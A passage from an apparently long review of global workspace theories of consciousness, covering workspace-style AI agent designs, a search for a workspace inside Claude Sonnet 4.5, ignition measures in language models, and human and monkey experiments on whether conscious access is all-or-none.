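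Their example is a set of characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created for Smallville, a simulated town. Each character used a language model to plan its day and kept everything it perceived, believed and intended in a single list. The list stored and manipulated information much as a workspace would, but nothing had to compete to get onto it, and it was not clear that the characters had modules working in parallel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore thought it implausible that the characters were conscious by the theory's standard. They proposed dividing the list into a module for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. A function would then pick 50 items that could go forward to the workspace. These would always be the 10 most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that scored highest on importance, relevance and recency.

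This is a variant of winner-take-all in which many items win and some places are reserved. Ten perceptions go forward even in a dull scene, and an important belief can be left out while a faint sound goes forward. The only threshold is in an optional step that removes an item already in the workspace if it scores below, for example, the median of the newcomers. That threshold controls how long an item stays, and it changes with the scores of the competing items.

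Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did not build the system. They consider the objection that their conditions are too easy to meet, since a network of just five neurons might come close to meeting them, with two neurons for sensing, two for the workspace and one for movement. They reply that most functional theories of consciousness have this problem, and that if some further condition is missing, a system built on a language model would probably meet it too. The reply is fair, but if the five neurons are not conscious, their list of conditions is incomplete by their own account.

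A more recent design makes every module a language model. In April 2026, Wenlong Shang presented Global Workspace Agents in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*. It has five modules, which differ mainly in their instructions, and each cycle runs as follows:

1. The Attention agent decides what to look up in long-term memory.
2. The Generator writes several candidate thoughts.
3. The Critic gives each thought a score from −5 to +5 and a short comment.
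4. The Meta agent chooses one thought, which enters short-term memory, and decides whether to keep thinking or to answer.
5. If it decides to answer, the Response agent puts the chosen thought into words for the user.

The Meta agent does not have to choose the thought with the highest score. It is instructed to judge which one "feels most true, complete, and worth expressing". Entry therefore depends on a gatekeeper that reads every candidate, and the GNW's models have no such gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is feasible here because there are only a few candidates, all from one module. Because they share a module, the competition is between thoughts rather than between modules. Shang writes that each agent decides for itself when a broadcast calls for its expertise, but the published algorithm runs the agents in a fixed order.

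The design also tries to stop the system from going round in circles. It measures the variety of recent thoughts as an entropy, H, and sets the Generator's temperature, which controls how random its output is, by the formula

T = T(base) + α × exp(−βH)

where α and β are positive constants. When H falls, the temperature rises, and the Generator should produce less predictable thoughts. The formula for H, however, measures how clearly the latest thought belongs to one group of similar thoughts. An original thought that clearly belonged to a new group would also give a low H and raise the temperature. Shang published the code but reported no experiment, so it is not known whether the design thinks any better than a single language model.

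### Switching a workspace off

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) describes experiments on small neural networks that had learned to act in a simple grid world by imitating a program that knew the right moves. The workspace had four slots. New information went into the first empty slot or, if all four were full, replaced the contents of one particular slot. Information did not compete for entry, and its strength made no difference.

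Phua then reduced the number of slots. Measures of how widely information was available stayed similar as long as at least one slot remained, and collapsed when none did. The paper's abstract, however, describes a gradual decline under partial reductions. Phua calls the collapse analogous to ignition, but only loosely. The collapse shows that these networks depended on their workspace, but a test of ignition would have to vary the strength of the information and keep the workspace the same.

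When Phua added noise to the networks' internal signals, the workspace broadcast the noise along with the information, and performance became very fragile. Networks with an additional module that monitored the workspace performed much better under noise, even when Phua switched that module off, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. A workspace can spread errors to every module, and a threshold that kept out weak noise might reduce this risk, but Phua did not test one.

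### Searching inside a language model

In all these systems, someone designed the workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a workspace that nobody had designed. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each token through a series of layers. At every layer, a vector (a long list of numbers) represents what the model has worked out so far. The last layer's vector determines the next token.

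They started from reportability, the usual test of conscious access in people. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in its vector, h(ℓ), would alter the last layer's vector, h(final), at the same point in the text or later:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

Because the average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, it captures what the model is generally disposed to put into words rather than what happens to affect its output in one text. Combined with the model's last step, which turns vectors into tokens, J(ℓ) gives every token its own direction in the layer's vector space. At any moment only a few of these directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of them.

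According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the search found that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. A count of the characters in a line, which the model needs for routine formatting, stayed outside the J-space unless the model was asked for it.

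In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French" as the model read a Spanish passage. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space contents impaired flexible reasoning but left most basic abilities intact. These results are better evidence than the reports alone, because the method selects for contents that the model can report, which did not guarantee that reasoning would depend on them.

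If the J-space is a workspace, its modules are unlike those of the other workspaces. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate input processors. The J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's processing, and the circuits that write to it and read from it are spread across the layers. The broadcast also runs in one direction, from earlier layers to later ones, without the feedback loops that sustain ignition in the GNW. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the series of layers, and the fact that the model reads its own output, may partly make up for the missing loops.

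### Tests for ignition

Gurnee and colleagues saw some competition for the J-space but could not say whether it resembled ignition. In a commentary invited by Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They proposed testing a model that accepts images by showing it the same picture at different contrasts. Activity in the early layers should rise steadily with the contrast, while the J-space should switch on suddenly. At the critical contrast, repeated runs should fall into two groups, one with high J-space activity and one with low. A model's internal response to the same picture is practically identical each time, so an experimenter would need to add a little noise to see two groups.

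After Dehaene and Naccache had drafted their comment, further analyses tested the model on ambiguous input. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space quickly settled on one of the possibilities. Dehaene and Naccache take this as movement towards their prediction. It is good evidence of winner-take-all, but weak evidence of a threshold, because a system that always picks the stronger of two interpretations would do the same. The contrast test would distinguish the two rules, because a threshold would keep out a faint picture even if it had no rivals.

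The evidence on capacity is also mixed. Keeping a concept active made the model only moderately worse at arithmetic. The J-space held about 25 active concepts at once, far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. But many of these were different words for aspects of the same thing, and a later analysis found only one or two coherent ideas per layer, or about six altogether. These ideas changed abruptly when the topic changed. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the work as a landmark. As founders of the GNW, they have an interest in the theory's success, but they also asked for the missing test.

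Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to measure ignition in 12 smaller models. For each layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to read a feature of the input, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, from the layer's activity. The classifier's accuracy at layer ℓ was then fitted with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = low + (high − low)/(1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here "low" and "high" are the curve's two levels, ℓ₀ is the layer at its midpoint, and β, the Ignition Index, is its steepness. The index averaged 130.0 for standard transformers, which can draw directly on earlier tokens when processing each token. It averaged 68.7 for Mamba, a type of model that instead carries forward a running summary. When Rahbar shuffled the correct answers, leaving nothing to find, the index fell from 113.1 to 11.8 across the models tested.

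This control shows that the index responds to real information, but not that it measures ignition. A steep curve means that a feature becomes readable within a few layers. The GNW instead predicts a steep response to a gradually strengthening stimulus. Rahbar varied the strength of the input by hiding some of the tokens, and predicted that clearer input would give a higher index. It did not, and several models had their highest index when the input was poor.

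The numbers also need caution. By the paper's formula, most of the rise takes 4.39/β layers, so an index of 130 corresponds to about 0.03 of a layer, which is too small to detect with one measurement per layer. Almost a quarter of the fits reached the maximum of 300 that Rahbar had set. The paper gives the two Mamba models separate averages of 111.5 and 78.9 but a combined average of 68.7, which should not be lower than both. Three of Rahbar's four advance predictions were not confirmed in the predicted direction. One was that Huginn, which passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly, would have the highest index, but its index was below the average for standard transformers. Huginn scored much higher, at 234.8, when measured across the repetitions instead of the layers, but Rahbar made that comparison only after the first result.

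Nobody has yet shown a threshold for entry in a language model. The J-space can still be called a workspace, because LIDA and the Conscious Turing Machine each broadcast one content at a time to many modules, and neither needs a threshold to select it. A defender of the GNW can still reserve "conscious" for systems that ignite, but would then need evidence from brains that ignition contributes something the other rules do not. The modules in a workspace can also be of different kinds. A codelet is a few lines of code and Shang's Critic is an entire language model, so having a place in a workspace cannot by itself make a module an agent.

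## Whether access is all-or-none

In the GNW's simulations, a stimulus near the threshold either ignited the network or died away, and few trials ended in between. If people work the same way, they see a faint stimulus on some trials and miss it on others. The rival view is that awareness comes in degrees, so a faint stimulus gives a faint experience. The answer affects what it means for a module to "win" the workspace. If access has degrees, several modules could influence the rest of the brain at once, each in proportion to its strength.

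### Why averages cannot settle it

Average visibility can rise smoothly or steeply with a word's duration whether access is all-or-none or graded. Suppose full visibility counts as 10 and none as 0. If viewers see a word fully on 20 per cent of trials at one duration and on 80 per cent at a slightly longer one, and see nothing on the remaining trials, the averages are 2 and 8. The averages would be the same if viewers saw every word dimly, at 2, at the shorter duration and fairly well, at 8, at the longer one. A steep rise does not show that access is all-or-none, because a graded response can also climb quickly over a narrow range.

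The two views differ in how much single trials vary. Let L and H be the average activity in the low and high states, p the share of trials in the high state, and σ² the variance that ordinary noise adds. If access is all-or-none,

variance = σ² + p(1 − p)(H − L)²

The second term disappears when the person always or never sees the stimulus, and it is largest when they see it half the time. If access is graded and the noise is constant, the variance is simply σ². With L = 0, H = 10 and σ = 1, the two views predict these standard deviations:

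| Average activity | Share of trials in the high state, if all-or-none | Spread if all-or-none | Spread if graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 80% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 9.8 | 98% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

If access is all-or-none, a histogram of single trials should also be bimodal near the threshold, with two humps, and a stronger stimulus should move trials from the lower hump to the upper one. If access is graded, the histogram should have one hump that slides upwards as the stimulus gets stronger.

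Noise can blur this contrast. Two equally common states with the same noise merge into a single hump if they lie no more than 2σ apart, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and scalp recordings are very noisy. A graded system can also imitate an all-or-none one. Suppose a signal x varies across trials with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then passes through the steep curve 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). Only 27 per cent of trials end up in the middle three-fifths of the output range, and the rest fall near the two ends. The outputs form two humps, but the system is not bistable, because each input has only one stable output. Two humps therefore show that intermediate outcomes are rare, but to show ignition, an experimenter also needs evidence that the high activity sustains itself after the stimulus has gone.

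### Ratings during the blink and behind a mask

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) asked people to rate the visibility of words shown during the attentional blink. The scale was continuous, because a yes-or-no question would have sorted any experience into two groups. People still mostly used the ends of the scale. They either identified a word as well as they did outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

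When Sergent and Dehaene used masking instead of the attentional blink to make words hard to see, the visibility ratings changed more gradually. People can evidently use the middle of the scale when it fits their experience, so a habit of choosing the ends does not explain the all-or-none ratings during the blink. But the all-or-none pattern appeared with only one of the two methods.

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, did find two groups of ratings under masking. They showed people a digit and then a mask of letters, with a delay of 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds. After each trial, people said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated its visibility. When there was no digit, they gave ratings above the lowest quarter of the scale on only 0.3 per cent of trials, compared with 97.4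 per cent at the longest delay. At the delays in between, ratings clustered near zero and near the maximum, with few around the 25 per cent mark. Most of the change from unseen to seen came between 33 and 66 milliseconds. Masking had produced gradual ratings in a 2004 study, so the pattern may depend on the particular targets and masks.

Del Cul and colleagues also recorded EEG, the electrical activity measured by electrodes on the scalp. Two early waves, the second beginning about 150 milliseconds after the digit, hardly changed with the delay. A later wave grew quickly as the delay lengthened, then levelled off. Only the P3, a broad wave that starts at about 300 milliseconds, followed the S-shaped curve of the ratings. With the delay held at 50 milliseconds, seen and unseen digits again differed only in the P3, although just nine people had enough trials of both kinds for this comparison.

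The EEG results are averages, so a graded system with a steep response could have produced them. Unseen digits at the 50-millisecond delay also evoked a small P3, larger than the activity after a mask alone, which favours such a system. Del Cul and colleagues interpret this P3 as a wave that reached the higher areas but did not ignite them, and the cortical activity they estimated for it falls to nearly zero within about 500 milliseconds. Their explanation is consistent with the GNW, in which an upward wave precedes ignition. But if missed stimuli can evoke different amounts of late activity, late activity alone does not distinguish seen stimuli from missed ones.

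### Where a missed signal is lost

Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, used electrodes to follow signals between areas of monkeys' brains, recording from the visual areas V1 and V4 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. On half the trials, a faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds. After another 450 milliseconds, the monkey looked at the place where the circle had been, or at a separate dot if it had seen nothing. The researchers called a circle hard if monkeys detected circles of that contrast less than 40 per cent of the time, and easy if more than 80 per cent. They compared activity on missed and detected trials at the same contrast.

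When a monkey missed a circle that was hard to detect, activity in V1 was 46 per cent of its level on detected trials, and activity in V4 was only 14 per cent. When a monkey missed a circle of medium difficulty, activity was 62 per cent in V4 and 33 per cent in the prefrontal area. For missed easy circles, the figures were 83 per cent in V4 and 22 per cent in the prefrontal area. Weak signals therefore tend to fade within the visual system, while stronger ones tend to get through it and fade later.

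When a monkey missed an easy circle, V1 and V4 were at least as active as when it detected a hard one, so activity in these areas did not determine what the monkey reported. Prefrontal activity matched the reports more closely. It was higher on detected trials than on missed ones at every contrast, and it was also higher when a monkey reported a circle that was not there. To check that the losses occur inside the cortex, van Vugt and colleagues stimulated V1 electrically, which makes a monkey see a spot of light. When the monkey missed the spot, V4 produced 16 per cent of its normal response with weak currents, 42 per cent with medium ones and 83 per cent with strong ones.

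This is good evidence about where signals get lost, but not about whether access is all-or-none. Van Vugt and colleagues compared the average detected trial with the average missed one, and these averages can differ sharply even if single trials vary by degrees. They also acknowledge that the prefrontal neurons they recorded help plan eye movements. The monkeys answered with one of two eye movements, so these neurons would have shown two kinds of activity even if the monkeys' perception had been graded. The stronger support for the GNW is that prefrontal activity on detected trials continued until the eye movement, long after the circle had disappeared.

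Detected and missed trials already differ somewhat before the stimulus appears. Van Vugt and colleagues combined measures such as pupil size and brain rhythms and could predict with almost 60 per cent accuracy whether the monkey would detect the circle. A 2017 study of people, *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, concluded that small differences in the brain's starting state don't change its later course, but large ones can switch it to the course that accompanies unconscious processing. A system with two stable outcomes would behave this way.

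### Single trials with faint vowels

*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) analyzed single trials. Twenty people listened for a 200-millisecond French vowel in continuous noise. The vowel came at five levels of loudness around the threshold, and some trials contained only noise. Each person had 160 trials of each kind. Participants named the vowel and rated how audible it was on an 11-point scale. In all 20 people, the ratings varied most near the threshold. At the two levels closest to it, the ratings formed two groups, one at about zero and another above the middle of the scale.

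Sergent and colleagues trained a classifier for each person to distinguish the loudest vowel from noise alone, which gave them a single number for brain activity on each trial. For the first 250 milliseconds after the vowel, the best model was one in which activity at each loudness clustered around a single value, and that value rose nonlinearly with loudness. After that, a model with two separate states of activity fit best. For most of the time between 250 and 700 milliseconds, the probability that the two-state model described more people than either of the other two models was above 95 per cent. Average activity already rose nonlinearly with loudness in the first 250 milliseconds, before the two-state model fit best. This confirms that a steep rise in the average, which earlier studies had relied on, is a poor sign of ignition.

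The two-state model could also predict what people would report, even though the researchers had fitted it without using the reports. Given one trial on which a person heard the vowel and one on which they did not, it would rank the two correctly more than three times in four. The same people heard the vowels on another day without having to respond to each one. The variation between trials again peaked after 300 milliseconds, though at slightly louder levels, as expected when people are not listening for the sounds. This makes it less likely that the need to decide on an answer had split the trials into two groups. It is still possible, because people reported on a questionnaire after each block of 48 trials how many of the trials they had heard a vowel on, and some may have kept count.

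This is the best evidence so far for two kinds of trial. It is less conclusive about bistability, because the one-hump model adds its noise after the curve. If the noise came before the curve, as in the example with 27 per cent of trials in the middle, a graded system could have produced the same two groups. However, the two-state pattern lasted until about 500 milliseconds after the vowel had ended. Feedback of the kind in the GNW explains why activity should persist for so long, but a steep curve does not.

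### The case for degrees

Everyday experience seems to favour degrees. Shapes at dusk become clearer little by little, and a person can be vaguely aware of something at the edge of vision without knowing what it is. In 2004, Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard developed a scale for such experiences with the help of their participants, who looked at briefly flashed shapes of different colours in different places and worked out their own categories for describing how clearly they saw them. The result was the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four steps:

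1. No experience.
2. A brief glimpse, meaning a feeling that something was there, without any idea of what it was.
3. An almost clear experience.
4. A clear experience.

People used the two middle steps of the scale, and their answers about the shapes were more accurate at each higher step. Accuracy would not have risen so regularly if the middle steps had reflected random hesitation between "seen" and "unseen".

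Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, challenged the all-or-none result for the attentional blink by comparing methods of report. The scales used by Sergent, Del Cul and their colleagues had labels only at the ends. A person placing a cursor between "not seen" and "maximal visibility" may first decide whether they saw the word and then choose an end. The Perceptual Awareness Scale instead includes a description of each intermediate experience. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, reported that the all-or-none pattern did not extend to letters, or to a measure in which people bet on their answers instead of rating visibility.

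These results show that the pattern is not universal. They are weaker evidence that access is continuous, because people given four labelled steps will probably use all of them. A report of a "brief glimpse" could also reflect full access to a fragment, such as a patch of red, and no access to the rest.

Another argument for degrees comes from tasks in which people reproduce what they saw, for example by choosing a colour on a wheel. Most answers lie near the right colour, but some are scattered all round the wheel. It is tempting to conclude that people saw nothing on the trials with scattered answers and guessed. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* tested a different explanation, in which every trial provides some information. In a model of this type, each colour c on the wheel produces an internal signal:

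signal(c) = d′ × similarity(c) + noise

Similarity to the true colour is 1 for that colour itself and falls quickly to almost zero for others, so most other colours are about equally dissimilar to it. The person chooses the colour with the strongest signal, which is nearly always the true colour or a close neighbour when d′ is high. When d′ is low, noise often determines the choice, so the answer can be any colour on the wheel and look like a pure guess, even though the person had a little information.

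This single-continuum model easily accounted for the answers of 112 adults in four kinds of experiment, including the attentional blink, masking and Sperling's letter task. Scattered answers are therefore not evidence that access failed completely. But access may still have failed completely on some trials, and because the model describes only the answers, the late brain activity behind them could still have two states.

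### Could the decision create the threshold?

The colour-wheel model belongs to signal detection theory, which offers a general objection to the threshold. On this account, perception is graded and only the answer is all-or-none. Each trial produces a continuously varying amount of evidence, and a person says "seen" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. The person sets the criterion, and may set it higher when false alarms have serious consequences.

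The two accounts make different predictions about missed trials. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the criterion is 1.5:

| Average evidence from the stimulus | Share of trials called "seen" | Average evidence on missed trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no stimulus) | 7% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.9 |

If people report a stimulus only when the evidence for it passes a criterion, the evidence on missed trials should grow with stimulus strength, because many stimuli fall just short. If access is all-or-none, activity on missed trials should stay at the level seen without a stimulus. Sergent and colleagues tested these predictions using activity 300 to 400 milliseconds after the vowel. As all-or-none access predicts, activity stayed close to the no-stimulus level when people missed the vowel, and rose with loudness only when they heard it. The small P3 that unseen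 digits evoked in Del Cul's experiment fits the criterion account better, unless it was only a brief wave of activity.

Sergent and colleagues told people to answer zero if they heard nothing, to use the left half of the scale if they were in doubt, and to use the right half if they were certain. These instructions may have separated the ratings somewhat even if the experiences formed a continuum. They are less likely to explain why brain activity fell into two groups on the day when people did not rate each vowel.

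In *The threshold for conscious report*, van Vugt and colleagues proposed that the criterion may be the same as the ignition threshold. On this proposal, a person or monkey reports a stimulus when activity is strong enough to ignite the higher areas. More background activity before the stimulus brings neurons closer to ignition, which increases both detections and false alarms. Better transmission from lower to higher areas before the stimulus increases detections but not false alarms. The monkeys' recordings contained a separate marker for each of these two states. The proposal is attractive because it gives the criterion a physical basis, but it does not cover people who see something and choose not to say so.

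In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), punishing people with sounds or the loss of money changed the criteria they used to rate how clearly they perceived a stimulus. Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded that subjective ratings do not reliably measure what researchers want them to measure. Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) replied in a *Comment* that earlier experiments had already shown the main effect, and that researchers have known the limits of such ratings for decades and still use them.

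Because the criterion can move, the boundary between "seen" and "unseen" in a set of ratings may not be the boundary of access, and studies that sort trials by ratings may misclassify some of them. But moving the criterion along a distribution with one peak does not create a second peak. Researchers could also use punishment to test the proposal from the monkey study. If punishment changes background activity and the share of trials that ignite, it changes access. If it changes the ratings but not late brain activity, it affects only what people report.

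### Ways to reconcile the two views

Part of the disagreement disappears if entry is abrupt but clarity varies by degree. In the two-state model of Sergent and colleagues, activity in the high state can rise with the loudness of the sound, and they found this rise on trials when people heard the vowel. A heard vowel can therefore be faint or clear, and a scale like the one Ramsøy and Overgaard developed could measure the difference. This account fits most of the evidence from words, digits and vowels, but not the glimpses in which people cannot say what they saw.

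Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, relate the difference to what people have to perceive. In an experiment they published with Wim Gevers in 2013, people saw coloured digits for varying short times and judged either the colour or whether the number was larger than 5. With longer times, visibility and accuracy rose gradually when people judged colour and more abruptly when they judged number. Simple features may thus become conscious by degrees, and meanings more suddenly. This would explain why the blink experiment with words gave an all-or-none result and the experiments with coloured shapes a graded one.

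Several results do not fit this account. In 2004, people gave masked words gradual ratings, even though words have meanings. Sergent and colleagues still found two states when they replaced the vowels with pure tones, although only five people took part and their task was to sort the tones into high and low. The steeper curve for numbers is also an average over trials, so it does not show that single trials fell into two groups. A better test would be to record single trials while people judge either the colour or the number of the same coloured digits. If the account is right, the distribution of late activity across trials should have one peak for colour and two for number.

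*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (Yang, August 2026) proposes that the function of conscious access is to translate the continuous quantities the senses use into the separate symbols that planning, language and logic need. The theory predicts that access changes which states resemble each other. Before access, a yellowish green should produce activity more like that for yellow than a bluish green does. After access, all greens should produce much the same activity. Yang reports no experiment. The theory also has to explain how people can consciously distinguish two shades of green if both have become the same symbol. It includes a return path from symbols to the senses, which might recover the shade, but the more this path restores, the harder it is to detect the predicted change.

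Sid Kouider and colleagues suggested in 2010 that access may be all-or-none for each part of a stimulus but not for the whole. A person might access the colour of a word and two of its letters and miss everything else. If a person accesses each of a stimulus's four features on half the trials, and the features enter the workspace independently, the person accesses exactly two on 38 per cent of trials, all four on 6 per cent and none on 6 per cent. Ratings of overall clarity would then form a single peak in the middle of the scale, even though no feature entered by degrees. If the features always enter together, the person accesses all four on half the trials and none on the rest. Experimenters could distinguish these cases by asking about each feature separately and checking whether the successes coincide. If they do, that would suggest that a whole coalition of modules ignites at once, while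 independent successes would suggest that a single module can get its result into the workspace without the others.

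## Whether ignition marks experience or report

The late brain activity that separates heard vowels from missed ones may come from remembering the sound or preparing an answer, a concern that Tse's group raised about masked words. If so, what GNW researchers call ignition may indicate that someone is about to use a perception rather than that they are having one.

### Recordings from inside the brain

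Some of the most detailed evidence for ignition comes from ten people with epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes inside their brains. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues showed them words for 29 milliseconds, each just after a mask. On some trials a second mask followed and hid the word. Without it, the word was visible. Patients judged the emotional tone of each word. Their average d′ was 2.24 for visible words and 0.02 for hidden ones. To remove the effect of the masks, the researchers subtracted the activity on matching trials that had a blank in place of the word.

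| Lobe | Electrodes | Responded to hidden words | Responded to visible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital | 55 | 40% | 76% |
| Temporal | 78 | 14% | 63% |
| Parietal | 24 | 17% | 50% |
| Frontal | 19 | 32% | 95% |

Hidden and visible words at first produced similar activity at the back of the brain, and clear differences appeared after about 150 milliseconds. Responses lasted an average of 60 milliseconds for hidden words and 378 for visible ones. Visible words also strengthened fast rhythms within areas and synchronised slower ones between distant areas. They increased Granger causality over long distances, meaning that the past activity of one area did more to predict the later activity of another.

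This is what one would expect if visible words ignite a wide network and hidden words do not. However, the frontal figures come from 19 electrodes, and large parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex had none. The GNW also had not specified which rhythms should change, so Gaillard and colleagues called that part of the study an exploration. They acknowledged that the main difficulty was that patients could do the task only when they saw the word, so some of the extra activity may have come from doing the task. They replied that conscious access probably improves performance, which makes it hard to compare seen and unseen words at equal performance. This explains why the confound is so common but does not remove it from their results.

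### The P3b without a report

The P3b, a part of the P3 wave, has the same problem. In Del Cul and colleagues' experiment, the P3 closely followed people's visibility ratings, but people had to rate every digit.

*The No-Report Paradigm*, a 2022 review, describes how the psychologist Michael Pitts and his colleagues separated seeing from reporting. In the first of three phases, people did a distracting task while an unexpected stimulus appeared, and at least half of them did not notice it. The experimenters then asked about the stimulus, which alerted everyone to it, so in the second phase people saw it while still doing the distracting task. In the third phase, they had to respond to the stimulus itself. Comparing the first two phases shows the effect of awareness, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the task. The P3 and the increase in fast rhythms appeared reliably only when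 people had to respond to the stimulus. Michael Cohen, Pitts and others later found that the P3b also disappeared when people saw images they did not have to report.

Defenders of the P3b can doubt that people were conscious of the stimuli they did not report. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* raises this objection to a related experiment by Pitts's group, in which people answered a questionnaire about irrelevant stimuli only after a block of 600 trials. They had to remember something unimportant from more than five minutes earlier on average. Someone who had noticed the stimulus on only a few trials might still report having seen it. Yet the visual awareness negativity, a wave over the visual areas that comes before the P3b, distinguished the stimuli people said they had seen from those they had not.

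Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested part of this objection. In their first experiment, people saw stimuli less well when they did not have to report them, but in the second, this loss of quality did not change the size of the P3b. So a somewhat fainter experience does not explain why the P3b disappears. The defender can still say that people often failed to access the stimulus at all, but would need evidence that this happened on most trials.

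The P3b may not be a sure sign of awareness either. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting one's perception*, Pitts's group reported a P3b to colours that mattered to people's task but that they had apparently not seen. The result was unexpected and did not occur with shapes. The evidence from touch is clearer. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity* (2025) found that touches near the threshold of detection evoked no larger a P3b when they were irrelevant to the task than when people received them passively. It also cites an experiment in which the P3b tracked awareness when people were trying to detect a touch, but not when they had to match touches to a visual signal, a task in which the absence of a touch mattered as much as its presence.

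The P3b therefore seems to depend more on whether a stimulus matters to the task than on whether the person perceives it. This undermines the P3b as a marker of access but is less damaging to ignition, because Sergent and colleagues found two kinds of trial even when people did not have to respond to each vowel. Dehaene now thinks that ignition can begin about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, earlier than the P3, and that its timing varies with stimulus strength and attention. A variable start is reasonable for a process that builds up to a threshold, but it makes the theory harder to test unless its proponents say beforehand where and when ignition should occur.

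### A test agreed in advance

They did so for the Cogitate consortium, a group of neutral researchers who worked with the proponents of two theories. The GNW's rival was integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another as a single whole. Its proponents expect the best network for this to lie mainly at the back of the cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported the results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had brain scans (fMRI), 102 had recordings of their brains' magnetic fields (MEG), and 34 were epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes.

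Participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images faced left, right or forwards, but their orientation was always irrelevant to the task. In each block, participants looked for two particular targets. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, the letters and made-up letters were irrelevant. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

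| GNW prediction | Result in the prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|
| Activity carries the category and orientation of an image, whatever the task | Category yes, orientation mostly no |
| A brief ignition 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appears | Responses to the image's appearance at 123 of 655 electrodes, with information about category at about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds |
| A second ignition when the image disappears | The predicted pair of responses at none of the 655 electrodes |
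| Brief synchrony with the areas that respond to faces or objects | Not with the planned measure, but present in the implanted patients with a measure added later |

To test the first prediction, the researchers trained a classifier on trials when faces and objects were irrelevant, then tested it on trials when they were relevant. It told faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy using the prefrontal electrodes and more than 95 per cent using those at the back of the brain, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It identified the orientation of faces with about 95 per cent accuracy using the electrodes at the back, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The prefrontal electrodes gave no sign of orientation, and the data were five to nine times as probable if these electrodes carried no such information as if they did. MEG gave 35 per cent accuracy for the prefrontal cortex, but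 this may have been signal leaking from elsewhere. The prefrontal electrodes also carried no information about which face or object a person was looking at.

The missing response to the image's disappearance is more surprising. According to the GNW, the workspace has to update when its content changes, as it clearly does when a blank screen replaces a face. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain the missing response, because the same analysis found the predicted pair of responses at ten electrodes in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared.

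IIT did better on duration. Its proponents had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active for as long as the person saw the image, and 25 of the 657 electrodes there did show this. But information about the orientation of faces faded after half a second, while the faces were still in view. IIT's main failure was on synchrony. The theory ties experience to the connections within the network, so it requires lasting synchrony between the early visual areas and the areas for faces and objects, which the experiment didn't find. In the supplement to *Adversarial testing*, Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi blame sparse coverage. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the consortium had relaxed its rule for which electrodes to include. The consortium declined to name a winner.

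Every image was clearly visible, so the experiment could test whether a proposed mechanism is necessary for seeing. If the mechanism is absent while someone plainly sees an image, seeing cannot depend on it, and a weak stimulus cannot explain its absence. Without unseen images, the experiment could not test the threshold, or whether ignition separates seen stimuli from unseen ones.

### How the workspace theorists answered

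The reply *GNW theoretical framework* counts several results as successes. Visible images briefly ignited the prefrontal cortex, regardless of how long they were shown or whether they mattered to the task. The reply gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, much wider than the 300 to 500 in the agreed plan. Still, prefrontal activity when people have nothing to report is evidence against the view that it only reflects reporting.

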